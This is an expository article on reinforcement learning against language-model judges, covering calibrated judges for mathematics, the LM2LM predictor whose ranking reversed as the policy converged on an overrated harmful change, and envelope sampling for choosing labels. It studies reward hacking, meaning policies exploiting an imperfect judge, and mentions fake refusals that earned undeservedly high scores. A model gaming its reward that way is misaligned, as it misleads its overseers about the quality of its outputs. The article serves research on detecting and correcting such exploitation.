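Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. The training algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, with a weak KL penalty.

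Two other runs were controls. One used the answer key as the reward, which should be about the best any judge could do. The other rewarded answers at random, because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

### How much the policies improved

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the trained policies on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. They graded these tests using only reference answers.

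| Reward used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average MATH500 response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

On MATH500, the policy trained with the decision judge scored 4.0 points higher than the one trained on random rewards (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05) and 0.1 points lower than the one trained with the answer key (−1.75 to 1.50). So the reward caused most of the improvement, and training with a judge that never saw a reference answer worked about as well as training with the answer key. The gains were largest on the hardest MATH500 problems, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%.

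The judge may have succeeded partly because it is much larger than the policy. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The checkers caught the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. A judge with 27 billion parameters that grades a policy with 1.7 billion has the easier task of checking a weak model, and Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

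The comparison between the two judges is less clear. The decision judge's policy scored 1.3 points higher, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy was ahead, at 74.8% to 73.9%. When the researchers retested the decision judge's policy from that point, it scored 74.85%, a change of nearly one point without any further training.

These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They reflect the choice of test problems and the sampling of answers, but each reward had only one training run, and a second run with a different random seed would give a somewhat different policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, advises against reporting even a 2-point accuracy gain from one seed, because variation between seeds dominates.

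Agnihotri and Kapoor propose running three seeds per reward next, but this may be too few. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of 0.8 points. Detecting a true difference of 1.3 points with 80% probability would take about ten runs per judge.

The AIME results are even less reliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that solving one more problem raises the score on such a test by about 3 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor sampled 16 answers per problem to reduce the noise, but they make no claims based on either AIME set alone.

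### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Because the researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the answer key, they could measure both calibration and ranking on-policy:

| Measured during training | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
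| Ranks the only right answer in a group of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Each judge graded the policy it was training, so the two columns are based on slightly different answers. But the policies started out the same and ended within about a point of each other, so the different answers probably explain little of the twofold difference in ECE.

Most of that error comes from the judges scoring too low on average. ECE is at least the gap between the average score and the average accuracy, so a gap of about 0.05 accounts for two-thirds of the decision judge's 0.074, and a gap of about 0.11 accounts for nearly four-fifths of the softmax judge's 0.141. Any part of this error that is the same for every answer to a problem doesn't affect training.

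The frozen maps may have caused part of the error, since both maps lower nearly all scores and both judges' scores then turned out too low. None of the training runs used the decision judge's raw scores, so the study doesn't show that Platt scaling improved either the reward on the policy's answers or the policy itself. The two judges differ in how well they rank answers as well as in calibration, so comparing them can't separate these effects. The comparison does suggest that the benefit of better calibration is limited, because halving the ECE, together with somewhat better ranking, made no difference on MATH500 that this experiment could detect.

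The gap between reward and accuracy hardly changed over the 100 steps, and the decision judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen above the accuracy. The answers got longer, but they grew by the same amount when the answer key supplied the reward, so the added length isn't evidence of exploitation.

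A hundred steps is a short test, though. Training used 3,200 groups, which is less than one pass through the 5,584 problems. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, the sharp rise in scores began only after 700 steps or more, so a flat gap over 100 steps doesn't rule out later exploitation.

### Why more than half the groups taught almost nothing

In 57% of the groups, the policy got all eight answers right or all eight wrong. The answer key gives such a group no gradient. A judge's scores within such a group usually differ a little, but if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, small differences produce small advantages. If eight wrong answers score between 0.02 and 0.05, no advantage can be larger than 0.03.

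A high share of unanimous groups is normal. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, the chance that a group is unanimous is under 1% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 43% at a success rate of 90%, and 66% at 95%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates, and found that 44% of groups would be unanimous.

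In Agnihotri and Kapoor's data, the base policy failed all eight attempts on 823 problems, or 15%. Most of the unanimous groups must therefore have been on problems the policy solved every time. The decision judge's better ranking could help only in the other 43% of groups, about 1,400 over the whole run. This is one reason a clearly better judge might not train a clearly better policy.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

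A judge should have more opportunity to help on hard problems, because an answer key provides no signal when every attempt fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new policies for 50 steps on the 1,758 training problems that the base policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts.

For this experiment, the decision judge also gave partial credit. It estimated which step of a solution contained the first error, and the expected share of steps before that error became a progress score. If $r$ is the calibrated probability that the answer is correct, the reward is

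$$r + (1-r)\times 0.5 \times \text{progress}.$$

An answer with a probability of 0.2 and a first error halfway through gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4.

To check whether the judge found real errors, the researchers had the base policy redo 800 failed solutions from either just before or just after the step the judge had flagged. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it started before the step and 6.9% when it started after. For a randomly chosen step, starting before or after made almost no difference (9.1% and 9.7%).

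The policy trained with this reward improved from 72.2% to 74.1% on MATH500, a gain of 1.9 points (interval 0.2 to 3.8). The answer-key policy reached 75.3%. The 1.2-point difference isn't significant, but the answer-key policy also scored higher on the training problems over the last ten steps, at 23.0% against 19.6%. A third policy, whose reward was 1 for a correct answer and half the progress score for a wrong one, reached 75.7%.

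The decision judge's probabilities averaged 0.28 on the policy's answers, but only 17% of those answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.11. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones most of the time, with an AUROC of 0.89.

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the weaker training result. They note that correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. However, these averages must include the partial credit, because with 17% of answers correct, the overall average would be 0.46, far above the average probability of 0.28.

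The average progress score on failed answers was 0.51, which implies that wrong answers had an average probability of about 0.21 without partial credit. For the overall average to be 0.28, correct answers must have averaged about 0.63. So partial credit, not calibration, reduced the difference between right and wrong answers from about 0.42 to 0.32.

Recalibration wouldn't necessarily widen the difference either. Adjusting for the lower success rate with the label-shift formula changes a score of 0.63 to 0.38 and a score of 0.21 to 0.09. The average score would then be about right, but the difference between these two answers would shrink from 0.42 to 0.29. Agnihotri and Kapoor call recalibration on about a hundred hard answers "the direct fix". It should correct the probabilities, but they haven't tested whether it would improve the policy. The judge gave 35% of the correct answers a probability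 below 0.5, and recalibrating with an increasing function would still rank them below the wrong answers that scored higher.

### Does label shift explain both errors?

The judge's scores were too high on the hard problems and slightly too low on the full set. Label shift predicts the direction of both errors. The success rate was 36% on the calibration answers, 17% on the hard problems, and well above 36% on the full set. A calibration map fitted to answers with a 36% success rate should overstate success on the hard problems and understate it on the full set.

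The size of the error on hard problems also fits. The decision judge's AUROC on the calibration benchmark's mathematics answers was 0.877. Assume that the log-odds of its scores follow bell curves of equal width among right and wrong answers. A calibrated judge with that AUROC and a 36% success rate would then give right answers an average score of 0.63 and wrong answers 0.21, the same values as the estimates from the hard run. If only the share of correct answers changes, the new average score is

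$$0.17\times 0.63 + 0.83\times 0.21 = 0.28,$$

which is what Agnihotri and Kapoor measured.

Other measurements are also consistent with label shift. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, and AUROC rose only from 0.877 to 0.89. Here, label shift would also make every score too high, so the ECE would equal the gap between average score and accuracy, and both were 0.11. The bell curves predict that 68% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones would score above 0.5, and the measured shares were 65% and 9–10%.

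The good fit makes sense given how the researchers chose the problems. They kept problems that the policy had failed most of the time, so they selected answers largely by correctness. That changes the proportions of right and wrong answers more than it changes how the judge scores either kind.

On the full set, label shift correctly predicts the direction of the gap but overestimates its size. Agnihotri and Kapoor show the training accuracy only as a graph, but from the counts above, it was roughly 57% to 71%. For that range, the same calculation predicts an average score 0.12 to 0.20 below the accuracy, while the measured gap was only about 0.05. The AUROC was 0.956, much higher than on the calibration answers, so the distribution of scores among right answers, wrong answers or both must have changed too.

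The easy problems probably explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers recognize correct answers more often on easy problems, while their ability to spot wrong answers shows no consistent trend with difficulty. Right answers to easy problems should therefore get higher scores than right answers in the calibration data, which had few easy problems. This partly offsets the error from using a map fitted at a lower success rate.

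Errors on different problems also cancel in the average. The hard problems make up 31% of the full set. If the judge also scored them 0.11 too high during the full run, it must have scored the rest about 0.12 too low to give an overall gap of −0.05. A single shift parameter can't correct both errors because they have opposite signs.

### Applying the mathematics fit to other domains

The benchmark of Frick and colleagues also has 1,024 answers in each of four other domains. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the maps fitted on mathematics to these answers without new labels. The table shows the ECE before and after.

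| Domain | Correct answers | Decision judge, raw | Decision judge, mathematics fit | Softmax judge, raw | Softmax judge, mathematics fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
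| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The mathematics fit helped the decision judge in all four new domains and hurt the softmax judge in all four. Both judges scored the same answers, so differences in success rate can't fully explain this. The decision judge's raw scores were apparently too high in every domain, so a moderate downward shift helped. The softmax judge's map lowers scores more and also compresses them, which suited its errors on mathematics but not its different errors elsewhere. On instruction following, where its ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300, its raw scores were probably already too low.

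Of the two maps, the softmax judge's produced the larger improvement on mathematics, reducing its ECE by more than half. That improvement, measured on the data used for fitting, did not show whether the map would transfer.

Even the decision judge remained overconfident on code. It gave 487 of the 1,024 programs a raw score above 0.9, but only 74% of those were correct. Code had the highest success rate of the five domains, so label shift would have made the judge's scores too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads a program without running it can't identify the unusual inputs that make the program fail. On science questions, 76% of answers with raw scores above 0.9 were right, compared with 87% to 94% in the other three domains.

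Refitting the two Platt parameters on 100 labelled answers from the new domain reduced the decision judge's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, averaged over 20 random splits. The refit was better than the mathematics fit in 19 of the 20. On science questions, the ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.075. All the reinforcement learning was on mathematics, so these results are for fixed answers from the four original models. Every domain in the table has an automatic check that can supply the 100 labels, but people would have to provide them for essays or advice.

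## A frozen predictor whose ranking reversed, and recalibration during training

The frozen judges in the mathematics experiments ranked the policy's answers well over a 100-step run. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, also trained a policy against a frozen judge, but after 128 steps the judge ranked the policy's outputs worse than chance. In a second run, they periodically gave the judge new measured results, and its ranking stayed above chance.

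### Predicting training runs instead of running them

The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, writes proposals for training small language models better. Each prompt describes a model family, a size, a training budget, a reference recipe and the results of earlier attempts. A proposal changes settings such as the architecture, the optimizer or the training objective. The true reward is the gain, which is the reference recipe's loss minus the loss after training with the proposed change. For ordinary left-to-right language models, the loss is in bits per byte, and all the gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

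Measuring a gain takes a complete training run. In Lin and colleagues' example, training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 prompts per update and eight proposals per prompt requires measuring 25,600 gains, which would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Most models in the study took less compute to train, and the 100 real runs the researchers made during the policy's training took about 11 GPU-hours each. Even at that rate, running all of the roughly 24,600 proposals that the policy wrote in 96 steps would have cost about $3.8 million.

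The reward therefore comes from a judge, GPT-6-sol, whose weights never change. It reads the task, the proposal and a list of real experiments with their measured gains, and predicts the proposal's gain. The first list held 100 experiments. Lin and colleagues divide each prediction by a scale for the task and clip the result to between −6 and 6. They train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation.

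Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested such a predictor, built on Claude Opus 5, in five research settings. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains averaged 0.51 when the predictor had no records and 0.77 when it had records from the same setting. These results gave good reason to expect such a predictor to rank proposals well, but the tests used fixed sets of proposals, and no policy had learned to write proposals that the predictor scored highly.

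### The error that training can't observe

Write $M$ for the list of records, $r_M$ for the predicted reward and $R$ for the measured reward on the same scale. The policy's average true reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_M] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R-r_M].$$

The true average score of the current policy's proposals is the average prediction plus the prediction bias, which is the average of true score minus predicted score. Training raises the average prediction, but the bias also changes with the policy, even though the predictor is frozen. If the average prediction rises from 0.5 to 2.0 while the bias goes from 0 to −2.0, the true average falls from 0.5 to 0, and the reward curve shows only the rise in the average prediction.

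To measure the error, Lin and colleagues had the policy write four proposals for each of 60 held-out prompts at several checkpoints. They ran the proposals and computed the advantages twice, once from predicted rewards and once from measured ones. The cosine between the two sets of advantages is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they mostly disagree. If the proposals' gradients had equal lengths and were at right angles, it would also be the cosine between the two policy updates. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of proposals for the same prompt that the predictor ranks correctly.

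| Measured on the policy's own proposals | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, steps 16 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Advantages with the right sign | 78% | 43% | 62% to 68% |
| Reinforced proposals that were really below average | 18% | 55% | 30% to 36% |

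With fixed records, the average predicted reward exceeded the average measured reward by about 2.0 at step 96. The negative cosine shows that the overestimate varied between proposals; a uniform overestimate could have been harmless. From step 96 on, the proposals with positive predicted advantages were on average worse than the rest of their group.

Up to step 16 both runs used the same records, yet 78% of advantages had the right sign in one run and 68% in the other. A difference of about 10 points may therefore be due to chance, but the later decline with fixed records is much larger.

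It may seem odd that the accuracy fell below 0.5, since a predictor that knows nothing about the new proposals should be right half the time. But training removes the proposals that the predictor correctly rates as bad, and keeps the ones it overrates. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of proposal:

| Kind | Predicted reward | True reward | Share before training | Share after a tilt with $\beta=2$ |
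|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −2.0 | −2.0 | 60% | 1% |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 52% |
| Overrated | 1.0 | −1.5 | 10% | 47% |

Before training, the predictor correctly orders 89% of the pairs that contain two different kinds of proposal. After training, nearly all such pairs consist of a good proposal and an overrated one, and the predictor orders only 3% correctly, although its scores have not changed. The true average still rises from −1.20 to −0.46 because the bad proposals are gone. Further training would lower it toward −1.5.

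### A harmful change that took over one model family

One of the changes the predictor overrated was to NanoChat, a family of small models based on Andrej Karpathy's open training code. The change alters how many tokens the optimizer processes before each update. None of the first 100 records included it. The predictor estimated its reward at 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward on held-out prompts was about −1.46.

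At the start, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals in training contained this change. With fixed records, the share reached 79% by step 64, both in training and on held-out prompts. At step 96, this policy's NanoChat proposals made the models worse on average, with a mean gain of −10.84.

A policy that settles on one change isn't necessarily exploiting the predictor. In the run with updated records, the share of OLMo-3 proposals that switched to an optimizer with orthogonalized momentum rose from 7% to 78%. The predictor was right about this optimizer, since 93% of the held-out OLMo-3 proposals that used it improved the model. It also gave the optimizer a strongly negative reward on NanoChat, where the optimizer did harm. A developer couldn't have distinguished this case from the bad one by the shares alone, which were 78% and 79%.

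Wang and colleagues describe another error on NanoChat, whose reference recipe already uses Muon, an optimizer of this kind. A simple nearest-neighbour method, which relies on the most similar records, predicted that a variant of Muon would help because similar changes had helped other families, but the variant hurt. A language model without records predicted the loss almost exactly, presumably because it took the reference recipe into account. Records are useful only if the predictor can identify which ones apply.

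### Running the proposals that the predictor rates highest

Lin and colleagues call their method LM2LM, and its remedy works as follows:

1. They train the policy for 16 steps, using predictions based on the first 100 records.
2. They take the current policy's proposals that have no measured outcome yet and pick those with the highest predicted rewards, spread across tasks and prompts.
3. A coding agent implements each of these proposals, and one training run measures its gain.
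4. They add the task, the proposal and the gain to the predictor's list, whether or not the change helped.
5. They resume training with the longer list, which then stays fixed until the next update.

The updates after steps 16, 40 and 64 added 31, 38 and 31 records. That makes 100 new real runs, or about one for every 250 proposals that the policy wrote in 96 steps. A fourth update added 36 more records for the measurements up to step 128.

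The real runs go to the highest-rated proposals, where an overestimate does the most damage because training is about to make those proposals more common. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues similarly calculated that accuracy mattered most among the top scores. The records also come from the current policy, so they cover changes that the first list lacked.

The first update included seven proposals with the harmful NanoChat change, five of which made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a reward of −1.66, close to the real −1.46. The change's share of the NanoChat training proposals kept growing to 45% at step 24, then fell to 8% by step 64. At step 96, the average NanoChat gain was −1.89. On all 17 NanoChat prompts, the policy did better than the one trained with fixed records. Neither policy improved NanoChat on average, but the reference recipe leaves little room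 for improvement.

The two policies wrote different proposals, so comparing their accuracies mixes the effect of the records with the effect of the proposals. To separate them, Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals with both the first 100 records and the updated list. With the updated list, pairwise accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.64 at step 64 and from 0.44 to 0.61 at step 128. This is the cleanest evidence in the study because only the records differ, and neither list contained any outcomes on these held-out prompts.

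### The same number of real runs, spent differently

New records might help only because they add more data. To test this, Lin and colleagues gave three versions of the predictor a total of 200 real runs each. The table shows the average gain of the policy's proposals at step 96 on the 60 held-out prompts. Before training, the policy's average was −7.94.

| How the second 100 records were chosen | Average gain |
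|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals of the current policy, in three updates | 17.06 |
| Random extra records, available from the start | 14.76 |
| Random proposals of the current policy, in three updates | 10.84 |

The highest-rated proposals won even though the predictor had all 200 records only for the last third of training. But their lead over random extra records is only 2.3. The winning policy's gain moved from 18.01 at step 64 to 17.06 at step 96 and 19.40 at step 128, and Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs with other random seeds. The 60 prompts also come from only seven tasks. Twelve of the prompts, from the Qwen3 family, supply about four-fifths of the total gain, so a difference on that family alone could produce the whole lead.

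Surprisingly, random proposals from the current policy did worst, even though they come from the right distribution. Part of the reason is that the first random batch contained no example of the harmful NanoChat change, so the change's share climbed to 80% at step 48 before the second update brought it down. But the change had nearly disappeared in both runs by step 96, so this delay can't explain much of the final difference.

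Most of the difference comes from a single record. The first random batch included an OLMo-3 proposal that replaced part of the model's attention mechanism and happened to improve its task by 1.43%. After receiving this record, the predictor raised its average reward for such proposals from about −0.6 to 0.8, and later to 1.2. On held-out OLMo-3 prompts, 53% of the policy's proposals then made this kind of replacement, and those proposals had an average gain of −16.4. The overall average gain on OLMo-3 was −6.37, down from 7.39 with highest-rated selection.

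OLMo-3 supplies 29 of the 60 prompts, so this drop alone lowers the overall average by 6.65, slightly more than the entire difference of 6.22. Across the other families combined, random selection did slightly better. Highest-rated selection would probably have skipped this proposal, because the predictor rated the change poorly at the time. But it could just as well select a highly rated proposal whose success is misleading. The result shows that one true measurement can do great damage if the predictor generalizes too far from it, but it is weaker evidence that random selection is worse in general.

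The researchers measured the reversed ranking only with the first 100 records. They don't report whether the ranking would also have reversed with a fixed list of 200, or whether it would have taken longer to do so. Training with fixed records was still useful, as the 14.76 shows. The true average also improved in the example with three kinds of proposal, while the ranking went wrong.

Prediction errors also entered training through the prompts. To create more prompts, Lin and colleagues filled the histories of earlier attempts with the policy's own proposals and their predicted gains. An overrated change could therefore appear in later prompts as a success. Better predictions improve both the rewards and these histories, and the comparisons don't separate the two effects.

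### Why the reward stays fixed between updates

The same reward function has to score every output in a group. Suppose a group holds eight copies of the harmful NanoChat change, and a new record arrives after the predictor has scored four of them. If the first four get 0.90 and the other four get −1.66, identical proposals receive advantages of +1.28 and −1.28.

Fixing the reward within each group would prevent this. Lin and colleagues fix it for 16 to 32 steps, which also makes changes in the average reward easier to interpret. If the average rises between predictor updates, the policy's proposals or prompts must have changed, because the predictor hasn't. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, freezes its judge because a shifting reward makes it unclear which outputs deserve credit and can make training unstable.

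The scale for each task also stays fixed between updates. It depends on the spread of the predicted gains, which shrinks as the policy's proposals become more alike. Recomputing it at every step would therefore magnify small differences more and more, much as GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The researchers never let the scale fall below the standard deviation of three runs of the reference recipe, so training doesn't magnify differences smaller than ordinary noise.

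Other methods alternate in the same way. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a policy for a set number of steps while the model that writes the grading criteria stays fixed, then trains that model on the policy's new outputs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports such schedules by calculating gradient noise. If the criteria stay fixed while the judge learns, differences between sets of criteria can't add noise to the judge's updates.

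When the reward is fixed, training keeps reinforcing an error until the next update. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives an example of late correction. It trained a small policy in four rounds of 6,000 steps each. Before each round, it collected new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and retrained the reward model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The gap between the learned and the true reward shrank from round to round, though the gains tapered off after the third. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, and LM2LM also keeps its old records.

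In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. LM2LM never restarts its policy, yet the policy abandoned the harmful NanoChat change. The first update came after only 16 steps, when the policy still wrote many other proposals that training could reinforce instead.

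### How much carries over to ordinary judges

A developer with a judge for essays or advice could easily copy the schedule, since a hundred human labels cost far less than a hundred training runs. Picking the highest-rated outputs to label wouldn't bias a calibration map, as long as the choice depends only on the score, because the map needs only the average true reward at each score.

But refitting a map would not have had the same effect as the new records. The predicted reward was up to 1.25 for the harmful NanoChat change and 1.0 to 2.0 for the helpful optimizer on OLMo-3, so no function of the score could have separated them where their scores overlapped. After the first update, the predictor lowered its reward for the NanoChat change to −1.66 and kept rewarding the OLMo-3 optimizer, because each record identified the change it was about. The increasing map that *Scaling Automatic Research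 Agents via World Models* keeps refitting during training could at best have tied the harmful change with better proposals that scored lower.

The nearest equivalent for an ordinary judge is to put labelled outputs into its prompt, or to retrain it on them. Whether examples in the prompt help depends on how closely the next output resembles them. They suit training recipes, because each proposal is a list of explicit settings and the policy repeatedly writes the same change. They are less useful for proofs, since an error in one proof rarely helps predict where the next will go wrong.

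Correcting a judge through its prompt may also fail to generalize. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 15 examples until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 code repositories the judge agreed only 51.9% of the time.

Retraining has worked where success is easy to check. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics method that refits its reward model on the policy's attempts between training rounds. On two tasks with a real robot arm, success rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, 8 to 12 points better than with a fixed reward model.

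LM2LM also depends on a true reward that a training run can measure precisely. On the held-out tasks behind the 60 prompts, repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of only 0.0007 to 0.0056 bits per byte. But training on a measured reward doesn't always improve the best ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a policy directly on the results of real experiments, and the average idea improved but the best ones didn't, because the policy settled on simple ideas. Lin and colleagues gave a small bonus for less common kinds of change, and the best of four proposals improved along with the average.

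Labels for essays have to come from people or from another judge. The highest-rated outputs are the most likely to get undeservedly high scores from that other judge too, as the fake refusals did in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

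## Choosing which outputs to label before training: envelope sampling

Lin and colleagues chose their new records during training, from proposals that the policy was already writing. A developer may want to correct the judge before the main training run, when the outputs that will later cause trouble are still rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues work out which outputs to label in that case. Their procedure has three steps:

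1. They draw a small number of outputs from some distribution $\rho$ and obtain the true reward for each.
2. They use these labels to recalibrate the judge. This can be any change that brings its scores closer to the labels, such as a rewritten rubric, so it is broader than fitting a calibration map.
3. They train the base policy against the recalibrated judge.

The usual choice for $\rho$ is the base policy. The developer can instead train a policy once against the uncorrected judge and use this judge-optimized policy only as a source of outputs to label. Envelope sampling also takes outputs from the judge-optimized policy, but favors those that this policy rarely produces. *PILAF* had already proposed interpolating between policies to choose responses for preference labels.

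### Why a small average error can do great damage

Write $R$ for the true reward, $r$ for the recalibrated judge, $\pi_r$ for the exponential tilt on $r$, and $\pi_R$ for the tilt on the true reward. Let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty. The regret is how far $\pi_r$ falls short of $\pi_R$ on $J$, and it obeys

$$J(\pi_R)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\; C(\rho)\;\operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(R-r).$$

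The variance measures the recalibration error on $\rho$, the distribution that supplied the labels. The bound uses a variance rather than a mean square because the same error on every output leaves the tilt unchanged. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ compares $\rho$ with the policies that training could reach. Blending $r$ and $R$ in different proportions gives a path of policies from $\pi_r$ to $\pi_R$, and $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any of these policies and its probability under $\rho$. A weaker KL restraint means a larger $\beta$ and a larger bound.

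The proof starts from an exact formula. If $\pi_t$ is the policy a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the regret equals

$$\beta\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_t}(R-r)\,dt.$$

So the regret depends on the judge's errors on the outputs of those policies, regardless of where the labels came from. Each output is at most $C(\rho)$ times as likely under those policies as under $\rho$, so the variance under them is at most $C(\rho)$ times the variance under $\rho$.

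Suppose 99% of the base policy's outputs are good, with a true reward of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good ones correctly but gives the bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on base-policy outputs is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. With $\beta=6$, the tilt multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by $e^6$, or about 403, so they make up 4.03 / (4.03 + 0.99) = 80% of the trained policy's outputs.

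With base-policy labels, the coverage factor is 80 because bad outputs become 80 times as common, and the regret bound is about 9.5. The exact regret is 1.3, so the bound is loose, but it still shows the problem.

Suppose half the labeled outputs are good and half are bad, and the recalibrated judge still has an error variance of 0.04 on them. Its error on the bad outputs, relative to the good ones, can be at most 0.4. The judge therefore scores the bad outputs −0.6 or lower, so the trained policy produces them at most 0.03% of the time. On base-policy outputs, an uncorrected judge could have the same error variance.

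### How many labels rare errors require

If all the bad outputs were alike, labeling one of them might be enough to repair the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze the opposite extreme, in which $K$ different bad outputs have total probability $\epsilon$ and each label corrects the score of only one output. Repairing the judge fully then requires labeling every bad output.

An output sampled from the base policy is a particular bad output with probability $\epsilon/K$, so the number of labels needed grows like $(K/\epsilon)\log K$. Envelope sampling raises this probability to at least $1/(2(K+1))$, so the number of labels grows like $K\log K$, a rate that no other source of labels can improve on. The envelope guarantee assumes that training on the uncorrected judge would make at least half of the outputs bad, and that the set of rewards behind the envelope, defined below, is wide enough.

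If 20 bad outputs together make up 1% of the base policy's outputs, labelling all of them takes an average of about 7,200 samples from the base policy. Sampling from the envelope takes at most about 150. A large but incomplete set of labels doesn't help much. After 1,000 base-policy labels, about 12 of the 20 bad outputs are still unlabelled, and with $\beta=6$ the trained policy still produces bad outputs about 71% of the time. Even if only one bad output were unlabelled, it would make up 17% of the trained policy's outputs.

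### Building the envelope

Before labelling, nobody knows the true reward or the scores that the recalibrated judge will give. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both are near the judge's current scores in two respects. On the judge-optimized policy's outputs, the difference from the current score has a standard deviation of at most $M$, and its largest and smallest values are at most $S$ apart. Each reward $f$ in this set $\mathcal{F}$ leads to its own tilted policy $\pi_f$. The envelope takes the highest probability that any of these policies gives to an output, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

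$$\bar\pi(y)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\pi_f(y),\qquad \rho^*(y)=\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\bar\pi(y).$$

This choice gives the smallest worst-case coverage factor, by an argument that goes back to Yuri Shtarkov's work on data coding. For any labelling distribution $\rho$, the largest ratio $\bar\pi(y)/\rho(y)$ is at least the $\rho$-weighted average of that ratio, which is $Z$. The envelope makes the ratio equal $Z$ for every output, so it attains the minimum.

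The maximum has a closed form. If the judge-optimized policy gives an output probability $s$, then

$$\bar\pi(y)=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}.$$

Take a policy with only three possible outputs, $\beta S=3$, and $M$ large enough that only $S$ matters:

| Output | Share under the judge-optimized policy | Highest reachable probability | Share under the envelope | Chance of keeping a draw |
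|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

With labels from the judge-optimized policy, the worst coverage factor is 17, because some reward in the set would raise C from 1% to 17%. Envelope sampling reduces the worst factor to 1.8.

The last column describes rejection sampling. The developer draws an output from the judge-optimized policy, computes the policy's probability for the complete text, and keeps the output with probability $e^{-\beta S}\,\bar\pi(y)/s$. The kept outputs follow the envelope exactly. In this example, the developer keeps about one draw in 11 and needs to label only those.

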